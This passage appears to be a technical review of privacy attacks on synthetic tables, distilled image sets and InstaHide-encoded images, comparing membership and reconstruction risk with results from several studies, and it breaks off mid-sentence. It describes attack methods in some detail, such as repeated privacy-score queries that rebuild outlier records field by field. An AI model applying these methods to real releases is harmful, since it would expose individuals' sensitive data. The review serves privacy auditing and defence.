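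The attacker knows every field except one for everyone in the original data; in one experiment, the unknown field was sex. The attacker computes thousands of statistics that combine three fields, such as the share of synthetic people who are married, employed and female, and uses the known fields to make them more accurate. If 60% of the married, employed people in the synthetic table are women, and the attacker knows that the original contains 50 married, employed people, then about 30 of them should be women. Each estimate gives an approximate equation for the unknown values. Linear programming finds a value between 0 and 1 for each person so that the total error across all the equations is as small as possible, and the attacker rounds the target's value to 0 or 1.

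Annamalai and colleagues measured the attack with the following game:

1. The challenger draws 1,000 records and picks a random target whose known fields are unique.
2. The challenger replaces the target's secret value with the result of a fair coin toss.
3. The challenger generates a synthetic table from the altered data.
4. The attacker receives the table and everyone's known fields, and guesses the target's secret value.

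Randomising the secret field, as in the game Mao and colleagues used, sets the baseline success rate at 50%, so any success above that must have come from the target's own record. The game does not test membership because the attacker already knows the target is in the data.

The researchers used US census survey data and records of San Francisco fire department calls. These were the results when they released a million synthetic rows:

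| Generator | Success of the attack | Average error in three-field counts (census survey) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAP, which adjusts synthetic rows until their counts match the real ones | 87.4% correct on the census survey, 94.8% on the fire data | 1% |
| BayNet, a statistical model of how fields depend on each other | AUC above 0.75 on both | 4% |
| CTGAN, a neural network | About 50% correct on both | 66% |
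| A baseline that generates each field independently | About 50% correct on both | 108% |

The attack failed only against generators whose tables were too inaccurate for most research. RAP's results are probably close to a worst case, since Annamalai and colleagues set it to match all the three-field counts, which the attack also uses. RAP is also essentially the program that Dick and colleagues used to reconstruct census records, so the same method of making artificial rows match many exact counts can both generate synthetic data and attack the original data.

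The attack on RAP was also less accurate on small releases. With only 100 synthetic rows, it was right about 55% of the time on both datasets, because small samples give imprecise counts. An auditor who tests a small sample could therefore badly underestimate the risk of a larger release from the same generator.

Adding noise to the counts that RAP matches makes RAP differentially private. At ε = 10, the noise reduced the attack's accuracy on the census survey by 38.4 percentage points, to about chance, but raised the error in the counts from 1% to 37%. At ε = 100, the error was 15%. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, so a better attack might still succeed.

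The main weakness of the experiment is how much it assumes the attacker knows. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that institutions sometimes release the same data in more than one form. The US Survey of Income and Program Participation, for example, is available both as individual records and as a synthetic version combined with tax data. An attacker could take the known fields from one release and use the other to solve for the secret field.

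### Privacy scores as extra statistics

Companies that sell synthetic data software often provide privacy scores with each synthetic table, such as the share of rows that exactly match a real record or the distance from synthetic rows to the nearest real one. The software calculates these scores from the real data, usually without adding noise, so each one gives an attacker another exact statistic. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined 12 companies, five of which offered no differential privacy and relied on such scores or related filters.

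The attacker is a customer who can generate synthetic tables, edit them and request new scores. Two requests are enough to test membership. Suppose the attacker learns from the first score that three rows in a table match real records, then adds Mr Marsh's row and requests a new score. If four rows now match, his record is in the real data.

Ganev and De Cristofaro's reconstruction attack, *ReconSyn*, needs no candidate record. The attacker generates many synthetic tables and picks out unusual rows, since these are likely to resemble unusual real people. The scores are averages or percentiles over a whole table, but the attacker can get one row's distance by submitting it with 100 copies of another row whose distance is known. An unusual row with a distance of zero is a real record.

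When a synthetic row nearly matches a real record, the attacker corrects it one field at a time. Suppose the row reads "71, M, N7, 10 days, yes" and differs from the nearest real record in one field. Changing the age raises the distance to two, so the age was right. Changing the length of stay does not increase the distance, so that field must be wrong. The attacker then tries other lengths until the distance falls to zero at 11 days, which completes Mr Marsh's record.

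Ganev and De Cristofaro tested five generators and counted how many of the outliers in the training data they recovered. The ranges below cover all five:

| Data | Outliers recovered by generating rows | Outliers recovered after correcting near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small version of a census income table | 96–100% | Not needed |
| Full census income table | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Larger census table | 15–84% | 82–99% |
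| Images of handwritten digits | 0% | 80–99%, including some with one wrong pixel |

The results on the digits data are the clearest evidence that the attack does not depend on generators copying real records. None of the generators produced a real outlier, yet the attacker recovered most of the outliers by using the distances. Training the generators with differential privacy did not stop the attack either. On the small income table, it still recovered more than 95% of outliers at ε = 0.1, because the scores were computed directly from the real data. It recovered about 79% of all training records even when the "generator" just picked random values for each field.

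Some companies also use a filter that deletes synthetic rows too close to real ones. In a simple two-dimensional example, Ganev and De Cristofaro generated 100,000 filtered tables and plotted all their rows together. The filter left a visible hole around each real outlier, which revealed its location.

These attacks rely on repeated access to the scores. The full attack used up to 5,000 rounds of generated data. With only one synthetic table and one set of scores, the attacker recovered 8–17% of the outliers in the small income table and none in the other datasets. Even in the income table, most of the records the attacker identified were wrong. A data holder who publishes one table and one set of scores is much less exposed than a company whose customers can request scores as often as they like. Companies could limit requests, but they often install the software on customers' own systems,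 where they can't monitor its use.

A standard membership audit would have missed the risk of reconstruction. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three established membership attacks on one outlier in the small income table. Against PrivBayes and MST, two of the five generators, the AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing. *ReconSyn*, which had access to the scores meant to show that the data is safe, recovered every outlier from both. The membership attacks used only synthetic tables, whereas the two-request test also used the scores and identified members perfectly. An audit therefore has to include everything the recipient will get, including the scores.

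## Synthetic tables tested for both risks

The attacks on synthetic tables described so far needed extensive access, such as everyone's known fields or repeated requests for privacy scores. A more typical attacker has only one published table and a few facts about one person. Golob and colleagues tested how much of that person's record such an attacker can fill in. They also ran membership attacks on the same kinds of release, so the two risks can be compared directly.

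The study covers thirteen ways of making a release and up to fourteen reconstruction attacks, six of them new. The team had already placed first among the attackers in a 2025 contest organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The study uses five public datasets: the 1940 census in Arizona, Californian housing, American businesses, a health survey that records diabetes, and Adult, an extract from 1994 US census data. Most of the detailed results come from samples of 10,000 people from Adult, which has 15 fields.

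Two of the thirteen methods edit the real table. Cell suppression, in the version tested, deletes every row whose combination of key fields matches fewer than five people and publishes the other rows unchanged. Rank swapping shuffles numerical values, such as ages, within groups of similar records and leaves the other columns alone. Five methods generate new rows without a formal privacy guarantee. They include Synthpop, which builds the table one column at a time, and TabDDPM, a diffusion model that turns random noise into realistic rows step by step. The other six are differentially private. One of these, MST, picks out pairs of closely related fields, counts how often each combination of values occurs, adds noise to the counts and draws new rows to fit them.

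### Filling in the hidden fields

For Adult, the attacker usually knows six quasi-identifiers: age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status. The other nine fields, including income and occupation, are hidden. The attacker never sees the original data, the generator's settings or any facts about other people.

In the basic attack, an attacker who wants to find out whether Mr Marsh has hepatitis C trains a standard model on the synthetic rows to predict hepatitis C from age, sex and postcode. The attacker then enters "71, M, N7" to get a prediction for him. The attacker trains a separate model for each hidden field. The simplest model finds the synthetic row closest to Mr Marsh and copies its hepatitis C value. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both can work without a copy of Mr Marsh's row, by using patterns that the generator has preserved.

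CoBP-RA, the best attack on average, also uses relationships among the hidden fields. It starts with the random forest's probabilities, then examines the 100 synthetic rows whose known fields are closest to the target's. Suppose long stays and hepatitis C occur together unusually often in those rows, and the forest gives a fairly high probability that Mr Marsh had a long stay. The attack then raises its estimate of the probability that he has hepatitis C. If the forest's prediction for a field is uncertain, that field has little influence on the others.

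Always guessing the most common value scores 50 on a yes-or-no field under the rarity-weighted score described earlier. This baseline averages 10.5 over Adult's nine hidden fields, because several of them have dozens or thousands of possible values.

Scores depended far more on the generator than on the attack. A random forest attack scored 16.0 against MST at ε = 0.1 and 52.3 against cell suppression. Across all the releases in the main comparison, it averaged 26.5, and the more elaborate CoBP-RA averaged 28.2. The linear reconstruction attack of Annamalai and colleagues never beat the best general-purpose model on the yes-or-no fields tested.

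Combining attacks did not help either, although different attacks failed on different people. An attacker who knew which attack to trust for each person would have gained 11.4 points, but the known fields gave no way to tell which one that was. The attacker's prior knowledge also matters. With only age, sex and race, a random forest scored 12.5 on a smaller set of hidden fields, compared with 11.4 for random guessing.

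### Membership scores for the same releases

Golob and colleagues ran two distance-based membership attacks. One is the nearest-row test described earlier. The other divides a record's distance to the nearest synthetic row by its distance to the nearest other real record, so that people with many close neighbours don't look like members for that reason alone.

A third membership attack uses reconstruction. It predicts a candidate's hidden fields, compares the predictions with the true values and treats a close match as a sign of membership. It should work if the generator has captured members' records more accurately than other people's.

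These are the results for Adult, using the better distance attack and a random forest for reconstruction:

| Release | Membership AUC, distance attack | Membership AUC, reconstruction attack | Reconstruction score (baseline about 10.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell suppression | 0.97 | 0.65 | 52.3 |
| Rank swapping | 0.87 | 0.57 | 25.7 |
| TabDDPM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 38.9 |
| MST, two privacy budgets | 0.50 | 0.49–0.50 | 22.1 at ε = 1; 25.4 at ε = 1,000 |
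| PrivateGSD (differentially private), two privacy budgets | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.51 | 18.0 at ε = 1; 21.8 at ε = 1,000 |

For synthetic tables made with MST and PrivateGSD, every membership attack does no better than guessing, yet the reconstruction score is about twice the baseline. This should worry an auditor, because these releases seem to pass a membership test and still let an attacker rebuild people's records.

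The reconstruction scores are less alarming when broken down by field. The hidden field "education-num" is a numerical code for the education level, which the attacker already knows. Another hidden field, "relationship", records whether someone is a husband, a wife or an unmarried person, which largely follows from sex and marital status. At ε = 1,000, five attacks on MST averaged 83.4 on "education-num" and 54.9 on "relationship". These two fields account for nearly nine-tenths of MST's margin over the baseline. The other seven hidden fields average about 12, against a baseline of about 10.

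The baseline is low because it assumes an attacker who ignores what is already known about the target. An attacker who knows that a man is married can infer that he is a husband without the synthetic table. The scores for income (59.3, against a baseline of 50) and occupation (12.9, against about 7) are better evidence that the release helped, but they are modest.

The pattern is also weaker in the health survey. With samples of 1,000 people, a random forest scored between 42.3 and 44.2 against MST, compared with a baseline of 42.5. The same attack scored 75.1 against TabDDPM and 75.6 against rank swapping, but the distance attack also identified members of those releases well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 1.00.

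The membership scores need similar caution, because Yao and colleagues showed that distance tests can miss exposed people. Their stronger attacks on outliers reached AUCs above 0.8 and worked equally well whether or not a release had passed a distance-based check. They found similar results for TabDDPM.

*Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, 2024) examined generators that work from noisy counts. According to Golob and colleagues, a 2025 paper with the same title found that membership inference against MST and PrivateGSD keeps getting stronger up to ε = 1,000. An AUC of 0.50 in the table therefore means that the attacks tested there found no signal, although at large privacy budgets there probably was one.

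### Members and outsiders

The memorization gap, the difference in accuracy between members and outsiders, is a better guide to whether the attacks recovered anything from real records. Golob and colleagues measured it on samples of 1,000 people from Adult. The attacker knew every field except whether the person had a high income, so the baseline was 50. The researchers averaged the results of three attacks and repeated the process on five separate samples.

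For Synthpop, the attacks scored 73.7 on members and 72.1 on outsiders, so almost all of the 23.7-point gain over the baseline would have remained if the person's record had been left out. For TabDDPM, the attacks scored 72.9 on outsiders, about the same as for Synthpop, but 86.4 on members, which is 13.5 points higher.

| Release | Memorization gap, in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
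| Cell suppression | 20.0 | 17.6 to 22.4 |
| TabDDPM | 13.5 | 10.9 to 16.1 |
| Rank swapping | 13.1 | 10.8 to 15.3 |
| Synthpop | 1.6 | −2.4 to 5.7 |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 to 4.5 |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1,000 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.9 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 0.2 | −1.6 to 2.1 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 1.0 | −4.5 to 6.5 |

Only the first three gaps differ clearly from zero. Cell suppression and rank swapping have gaps because their output contains parts of real rows. TabDDPM's output contains only artificial rows, but its gap is as large as rank swapping's. The other gaps may be zero, but with five samples the intervals are too wide to rule out a leak of several points for some generators.

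Golob and colleagues conclude that most successful reconstruction reflects patterns in the population. Their results support this convincingly for income, but less so for some health fields. For stroke, a random forest averaged 56.0 on members and 50.3 on outsiders across the generators, so nearly all its success depended on the person being in the data. The scores were 58.4 and 52.0 for diabetes, and 68.1 and 61.9 for high blood pressure. These averages include the three methods that memorise, which probably produced most of the difference. Population patterns predict stroke poorly, so an attack that infers it correctly is more likely to have found traces of a real record.

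Synthpop's small gap on income doesn't hold on the housing data either. Those records describe neighbourhoods, and the attacker estimates numbers such as house values, so a lower error means a better reconstruction. A random forest attack on Synthpop had an average error of 0.107 on records in the data and 0.140 on records outside it, almost the same difference as for TabDDPM. Another attack, which fits a single smooth trend to the whole table, found almost no difference, with errors of 0.121 and 0.122. A small gap can therefore mean that the auditor used the wrong attack, as can a low membership score.

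Dataset size can matter as much as the method. When Golob and colleagues increased the health survey sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people, the random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7, probably because each record had less influence on the model. Against cell suppression, the score rose from 58.6 to 87.1. In a larger sample, more people share their key fields with at least four others, so cell suppression publishes more rows unchanged. An auditor who tests a small sample could therefore overestimate the risk of TabDDPM and underestimate the risk of cell suppression.

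Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, apply the same kind of control to synthetic text. They split a private collection at random, generate text from one part, and search that text for rare details of people in both parts, such as a phone number that belongs to one user. A match with someone in the unused part is a "phantom", because the generator never received that person's data from the holder. In a financial dataset, 271 of the 763 matches with personal details were phantoms. Counting every match as a leak would have greatly overstated how much the generator leaked, although it clearly leaked something.

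A phantom can arise because the generator has learned a general pattern, such as a common area code, or because it produces phone numbers in a standard format anyway. It can also arise because a language model saw the person's details on the web before the data holder used the model. In that case, the comparison correctly shows that the holder's data did not cause the match, but the synthetic text still contains a real person's phone number.

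### Two readings of a correct guess

Suppose a release has no memorization gap, and an attacker uses it to infer correctly that Mr Marsh has hepatitis C. On one reading, the hospital has leaked nothing about him, because the attacker relied on a pattern among older men with long stays and would have reached the same conclusion if the hospital had deleted his row first. Researchers want the release because it preserves such patterns. Golob and colleagues say no informative release can avoid this kind of inference.

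The other reading focuses on the harm to Mr Marsh. An insurer who infers his diagnosis can refuse to cover him, whether the inference came from his own row or from other people's. The insurer can also use the release against people who have never been to the hospital. Golob and colleagues accept that correctly inferring someone's income or occupation is a real harm. They also note that European anonymisation guidance from 2014 lists inference among the risks that an anonymised release must resist.

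The first reading is the right one for deciding whether an attacker has rebuilt real records, because a score of 72.1 on outsiders cannot come from copying rows the generator never had. The release could still be harmful, depending on how much better the attacker can predict with it than with public data alone. Neither the gap nor the score's baseline measures this. An attacker could probably learn to predict income from a public census extract, but there may be no public substitute for a hospital's table of infections.

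### People whom each test misses

On average, the reconstruction and membership attacks rank the releases similarly, but they often rank individuals differently. For the 10,000 members of a TabDDPM release, Golob and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.41 between the simple distance score and the score from the reconstruction-based membership attack, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two attacks placed 3,269 members in opposite halves of their rankings, compared with about 5,000 expected if the rankings were unrelated.

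The people flagged only by the distance attack tended to have ordinary known fields but rare hidden values, and the release contained a near-exact copy of their record. Only 2% of them were among the 10% of people with the most unusual known fields. The reconstruction attack probably misses them because many other synthetic rows share their age, sex and education, and the model predicts the hidden values most common among those rows.

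The people flagged only by the reconstruction attack had no exact copy in the release. They were more often women or members of racial minorities. Of these people, 19% had highly unusual known fields, and their hidden values tended to be common. A distance test misses them because the generator has captured their characteristics without reproducing their rows.

The disagreement suggests that the two tests respond to different features of a release, so a person's good result on one is a poor guide to their result on the other. It does not show that 3,269 people are in danger. Splitting each ranking in the middle flags half of the members however safe the release is, and the reconstruction attack predicts membership only roughly, with an AUC of 0.62. Some people also score highly just because their hidden values are easy to predict.

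Average reconstruction scores also don't show who is most at risk. Using TabDDPM's release, a random forest reconstructed the most unusual tenth of people about three times as well as everyone else. American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up 1.1% of the data, had a score about seven times that of white people. With cell suppression, American Indians and Alaska Natives scored only 4.1, because the method deletes many people from very small groups. White people scored 29.8 and Black people, whose records the method more often kept, scored 61.0. A hospital's choice between TabDDPM and cell suppression would therefore affect which patients were most at risk. Scores against MST were low and fairly even.

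### Reconstruction and the privacy budget

Golob and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for the differentially private generators. A random forest's score against MST rose from 16.0 at ε = 0.1 to 22.1 at ε = 1 and 24.1 at ε = 10. It then levelled off, reaching only 25.4 at ε = 1,000.

The other generators behaved similarly on Adult. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added 5.7 to 11.4 points to the average score over three attacks, depending on the generator and which fields the attacker knew. For the generators tested up to 1,000, raising ε from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to 3.4 points. Three of the six showed no change distinguishable from zero.

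They say this happens because a generator can reveal only the relationships it represents. MST works from counts for pairs of fields. It can record that hepatitis C is more common among older patients and among patients with long stays, but no pair count can show whether the rate is especially high among older men with long stays. A larger ε makes the pair counts more accurate but doesn't add patterns across three or four fields. Once the pair counts are nearly exact, raising ε further does little to help an attacker predict a whole row.

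The exceptions fit this explanation. Scores against AIM and PrivateGSD kept rising beyond ε = 10, mostly because of the naive Bayes attack. This attack considers each known field separately, so it benefits from more accurate counts for pairs of fields. PrivateGSD's pair counts continued to improve as ε grew, and AIM began to measure larger combinations of fields.

Membership inference needs much less information. Tiny differences in the counts can reveal whether Mr Marsh was in the data even when they no longer improve any prediction about him. This would explain why membership inference against MST and PrivateGSD kept improving up to ε = 1,000 in the 2025 work. Raising ε from 10 to 1,000 with these generators may greatly increase the membership risk while hardly changing how well an attacker can fill in people's records.

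A table could have low reconstruction risk and still be useful. At ε = 1, a model trained on AIM's release to predict income performed 98% as well as one trained on real data, although this is only one task. AIM's memorization gap on income at the same ε was 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 3.0.

The levelling-off comes from these generators and does not follow from differential privacy. Suppose the hospital published each patient's hepatitis C status next to their name, reversing each status at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). This procedure, called randomised response, satisfies differential privacy for the published statuses. The published status is correct 90% of the time at ε = 2.2 and 99.995% of the time at ε = 10, where MST's curve has flattened.

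## Encoded and distilled image datasets

Encoded and distilled images are made only to train models, so people do not need to recognise what they show, whereas analysts must be able to read a synthetic table. Some researchers have treated the images' unfamiliar appearance as evidence of privacy.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a light form of encryption for hospitals and others that want to train an image classifier together without showing each other their pictures. To encode a private image, the holder:

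1. picks another private image at random, and four images from a large public collection;
2. blends all six, pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1;
3. flips the sign of each blended pixel with probability one half (pixel values are centred on zero, so they can be negative);
4. blends the labels of the two private images using the same weights.

The result is

σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + λ₄p₂ + λ₅p₃ + λ₆p₄),

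where x₁ and x₂ are the private images, p₁ to p₄ are the public ones, the λs are the weights, and σ is the pattern of random signs, which multiplies the blend pixel by pixel. The holder encodes every image again for each pass of training, with new companions, weights and signs, so each private image ends up in dozens of encodings.

Classifiers can still learn from the encoded images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on them was about 90% accurate, compared with 95% for one trained on the originals and 72% for the differentially private method that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline.

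They argued that the encodings were secure because an attacker would have to work out which public images went into each blend. Even with only two public images per blend, a brute-force search would take about 10^14 steps. They also conjectured that nobody could easily tell which encodings came from the same private image, since simple statistics looked the same for encodings of different images. To encourage attacks, they published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 secret images.

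### Linking the encodings and solving for the images

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour. They checked the copies against the true images, which they obtained through a separate weakness in the software's random number generator.

The attack starts by discarding the signs. If a blended pixel is 0.18, the release contains either 0.18 or −0.18, and the absolute value is the same either way. Huang and colleagues had pointed this out, but when they tested attacks on their own scheme, they first trained a neural network to guess the missing signs. This left about a quarter of the pixels wrong and spoiled the later steps. Carlini and colleagues worked with the absolute values directly.

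They then looked for encodings that shared a private image. They made their own encodings from well-known image collections, so they knew which pairs shared an image, and trained a network to recognise such pairs. The network was right 91% of the time. They ran it on every pair in the challenge and built groups by starting from one encoding and repeatedly adding the one most similar to the group. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96% of the time. Each encoding contains two private images, so the program finally assigned each encoding to two groups. This gave about 100 encodings for each private image.

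The last step solves equations, much as the census attack did. The blended labels show the weights. If a label is 30% cat and 20% dog, each pixel of the blend is 0.3 times the cat image's pixel, plus 0.2 times the dog image's pixel, plus an unknown amount from the public images. The program treats the unknown amount as noise and searches for the 100 images that leave as little noise as possible. It can't recover every pixel exactly because of the noise, but with about 100 encodings of each image, most of the noise averages out.

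The linking network compares two encodings that are both in the release, so the attacker never needs to check whether a particular picture was in the private collection. An ordinary membership audit, which starts from a candidate image, doesn't test for linking. The attacker also never has to guess a whole image, the obstacle that led Wen and colleagues to consider membership tests impractical for reconstructing images.

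Blending in more images helps the attacker, because the sum of many public images behaves more like the random noise that the equations assume. Huang and colleagues had suggested that it would strengthen the scheme. Releasing only one encoding of each image prevents linking, but Carlini and colleagues found another attack for someone who has the public images. It uses a network to restore the signs, then repeatedly subtracts the public image that most resembles the blend. In a test on 100 encodings, each made from one private and three public images, the attack identified all three public images in 69% of cases. When the signs were right, the remainder was a nearly perfect copy of the private image.

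### Limits on any useful encoding

Carlini and colleagues also proved two results about encodings in general. The broader one applies to any encoding from which someone can learn a non-trivial task with at least 51% accuracy. It shows that an attacker can find two datasets that differ in one image, but not in that image's label, and tell their encodings apart slightly more often than by guessing. The guaranteed improvement is only about 1/(3n) for a dataset of n images, or 0.003 percentage points for 10,000 images. This rules out the near-perfect secrecy that cryptographers aim for, but a hospital could easily accept a leak of that size.

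The other result is more worrying for schemes like InstaHide, which encode images separately from their labels. Suppose the same encodings could be used to learn many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture was taken outdoors or contains an animal. An attacker who can encode their own labelled images can train a classifier for each question and run them all on one encoding. The answers will usually fit the image behind that encoding much better than another image. If the classifiers are wrong about encoded images 10% of the time, and there are enough unrelated questions, the attacker has an advantage of about 0.79 in telling which of two images went into an encoding.

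Both results concern distinguishing between two possibilities. Carlini and colleagues say they do not rule out an encoding that resists reconstruction. An encoding could therefore fail a strong membership test and still prevent reconstruction of its images, although InstaHide did not.

### Distilling a dataset

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, optimises a small set of artificial images to stand in for the originals in training. One of the simpler methods, *distribution matching*, works as follows:

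1. Start with a small set of images, which may be random noise or a sample of the real ones.
2. Run the real and artificial images through a neural network with random parameters, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features.
3. Average the features over each set, and adjust the artificial pixels to bring the two averages closer together.
4. Repeat with many other random networks.

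For n real images xᵢ and m artificial images sⱼ, the method minimises the average, over random networks ψ, of

‖ (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(sⱼ) ‖².

A small network trained on 50 artificial images for each of CIFAR-10's ten categories classifies over 60% of new pictures correctly. The original set has 5,000 images per category.

### The dispute over "privacy for free"

In *Privacy for Free*, which won an award at ICML, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that distillation, used to save computing time, also protects the original images without any extra step. They reasoned that each of the n real images contributes only 1/n to the averages that the distilled images are made to match. For a simplified, linear version of distribution matching, they derived a limit of the order of m/n, where m is the number of distilled images, on how much leaving out one real image could change models trained on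 the distilled set. The limit does not cover real images used as starting points for the distilled ones.

Dong and colleagues supported this with membership tests on models trained on distilled data. When distillation started from noise, the membership advantage on CIFAR-10 was 1.06% (± 1.20 points), and a stronger attack based on shadow models had an AUC of about 0.5. When it started from real images, the advantage for those images was 64%. For comparison, the advantage was 92.8% for a model trained directly on a random 1% of the real images. They also found that distilled faces shared outlines with the most similar real faces but differed in details such as the shape of the eyes.

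Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that the 92.8% came from a test that counted only the images in the random 1% as members, whereas the test of distillation from noise covered the whole dataset. When they ran the comparison on the whole dataset, the advantage fell to 1.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the result for distillation.

The corrected figure also shows a weakness in the membership inference test. Releasing a random 1% of the photographs unaltered would not protect the people in them at all, yet a model trained on those photographs scores almost as well on the test as one trained on distilled images. The score is an average, so it hides the people who are exposed, as in the example of the ten hospital records published at random.

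To look for a worst case, Carlini and colleagues built two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed in a single picture. One category contained one image in the first version and two in the second. They distilled each version many times and trained models on the results. An attacker who queried the models about the extra picture could tell every time whether it had been in the data.

They also found the theory uninformative. In the linear version, each distilled image is its starting image plus the difference between the average real image and the average starting image. If the starting images are a random sample of real ones, the two averages are nearly equal, so the distilled images are almost unaltered photographs. If the starting images are noise, the distilled images are still noise, shifted towards the average real image. The proof also assumes that trained models follow a particular probability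 distribution, and that assumption by itself implies differential privacy.

Finally, Carlini and colleagues questioned whether distillation provided privacy without a loss of accuracy. The model trained on distilled data reached 59% accuracy. With the same network, DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to each update to achieve differential privacy, reached 61% at ε = 8. This comparison is fair for a hospital that could train the model itself, but less relevant to one that needs to share a dataset, since DP-SGD produces a model and no images.

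### Private images visible in a distilled set

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, repeated the test with more useful distilled sets and more vulnerable targets. They distilled CIFAR-10 to 1,000 images per category and targeted mislabelled pictures, which models tend to memorise. The attacker could access only the final model, not the distilled images. Besides distribution matching, Zhao and Zhang tested *gradient matching*, in which the artificial images must push a model's parameters in the same direction as the real ones, and *trajectory matching*, in which they must lead the parameters along the same path over many steps.

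| Protection | Starting images | Accuracy of the final model | Mislabelled members identified at an FPR of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 94.8% | 100% |
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.4% | 17.7% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Public | 80.4% | 0.18% |
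| DP-SGD | – | 83.3% | 0.40% |

Nearly all the leakage came from images that served as starting points. With distribution matching, the attack identified 89% of those images and only 0.16% of the others. About one private image in five was a starting point, so the attack identified 18% of private images overall.

Zhao and Zhang compared private images with the distilled images that trajectory matching produced from them, and could plainly see the private pictures in the results. They conclude that the method "entirely compromises" privacy when it starts from private images, even though the membership attack identified only 1.5% of the targets, far fewer than with the other two methods. They suggest that distillation changes each picture in an unusual way, and that the final model memorises the changed version but responds to the original much as it would to a picture it had never seen. This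 would leave the membership attack little signal to detect.

This is one of the clearest examples of a low membership score alongside exposed records, although the two findings involve different attackers. The membership attacker has only the model, whereas seeing the private pictures requires the distilled images. Someone with those images could probably also run a far better membership test by comparing a candidate picture with them. Zhao and Zhang judged the resemblance by eye and did not count how many private images were recognisable. An auditor of a distilled set should at least look at the images, and should give the membership attacker the images as well as the model.

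However, artificial images can leak membership without visibly resembling the private ones. Zhao and Zhang also tested a method in which a "teacher" model trained on private images labels artificial images, and a "student" model learns from those. One artificial image looked nothing like a particular private image, but the teacher responded to both almost identically. Training on such images passed on to the student what the teacher had memorised, and the attack identified 43% of the mislabelled members.

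### Real images or lookalikes

An attacker who has the distilled set can do more than look at it. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks five trajectory-matching methods, assuming that the holder publishes the set and that the attacker also has similar images from public sources. One of these methods can compress CIFAR-10 to 10,000 images with no loss of accuracy for the small network the paper cites.

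The attacker first trains a model on the distilled set and records how its error falls over time. From the shape of this curve, the attacker can infer which distillation method and type of network the holder used, usually with over 75% accuracy among 20 combinations. The attacker then trains a matching model, which should closely resemble the holder's own, and can examine its inner layers. On CIFAR-10, the membership attack on this model had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.98, and identified between 3% and 78% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Distilled sets that produced more accurate models tended to leak more. In one test, the attack identified 53% of members when it used the inner layers and 3% when it did not.

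These figures may overstate the leak. Chen and colleagues write that they distilled 80% of the training images and used the other 20% as the "member" examples for the attack. If that description is accurate, the "member" images were not used to make the distilled set, and the attack may have learned to recognise CIFAR-10 images without detecting which ones the holder had used.

To reconstruct images, they trained an image generator on the attacker's public images and used the matching model and the distilled set to guide it. They report success rates of up to 95% on CIFAR-10, but they count a generated picture as a recovered member if a classifier trained on the real data assigns it to the intended category. An ordinary photograph of a truck from the internet would usually meet this standard, even if it were not in the private dataset. This is a much weaker test than the one Cohen and colleagues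 proposed, which requires a reconstruction to fit the real dataset much better than it fits a fresh dataset.

Chen and colleagues show that the steering raised the share of generated pictures in the right category from 47% to 94% and roughly halved the distance between their features and those of the nearest real image. The attacker therefore learned something about what each category looked like. That could matter if a category were one person's face, but with categories such as trucks and frogs, the experiment produced lookalikes and did not show that any particular private image could be recovered.

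### Faces recovered without rote memorisation

Research on trained face-recognition models raises a similar question about what an attacker has recovered. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026) studies an attacker who has full access to such a model and tries to reconstruct the faces of the people it recognises. An attack counts as successful if a separate classifier identifies the reconstructed face as the right person.

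In one experiment, models were trained on photographs from which more than 97% of the pixels had been deleted. The reconstruction attack worked about as well as before, even though the models could not have memorised pixels they never saw. In another, the names on the photographs were shuffled so that a model could learn them only by rote. This model got 99.6% of the shuffled names right, but the reconstructions were much less like the real faces.

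Torp and colleagues attribute the risk to the features a model relies on. Visible features, such as the shape of a face, help an attacker draw a recognisable picture, while subtle patterns that people can't see do not. When the team trained a model to prefer the invisible patterns, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to a photograph.

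The finding concerns trained models, so it does not directly show what a distilled or encoded dataset would reveal. It also concerns a person's appearance, not the exact content of any one photograph. The shuffled-name result needs particular caution. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), an October follow-up, points out that a low reconstruction rate may mean only that the attack failed, so a model that had memorised its photographs might still reveal them to an attack designed for such models.

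## What partial reconstruction reveals about the whole dataset

Lookalike pictures and unnamed rows can reveal what kind of dataset they came from, even though they don't identify anyone. Suppose an attacker recovers 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patient records but can't attach a name to any of them. If 60 of the 200 patients have hepatitis C, the attacker can estimate that about 30% of all 10,000 do. This is called property inference, and it can work even when the recovered rows are incomplete or often wrong.

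### Estimating a share from recovered rows

If the 200 rows are a random sample, the standard error gives the typical gap between the estimate and the truth. For a share s and m rows, it is

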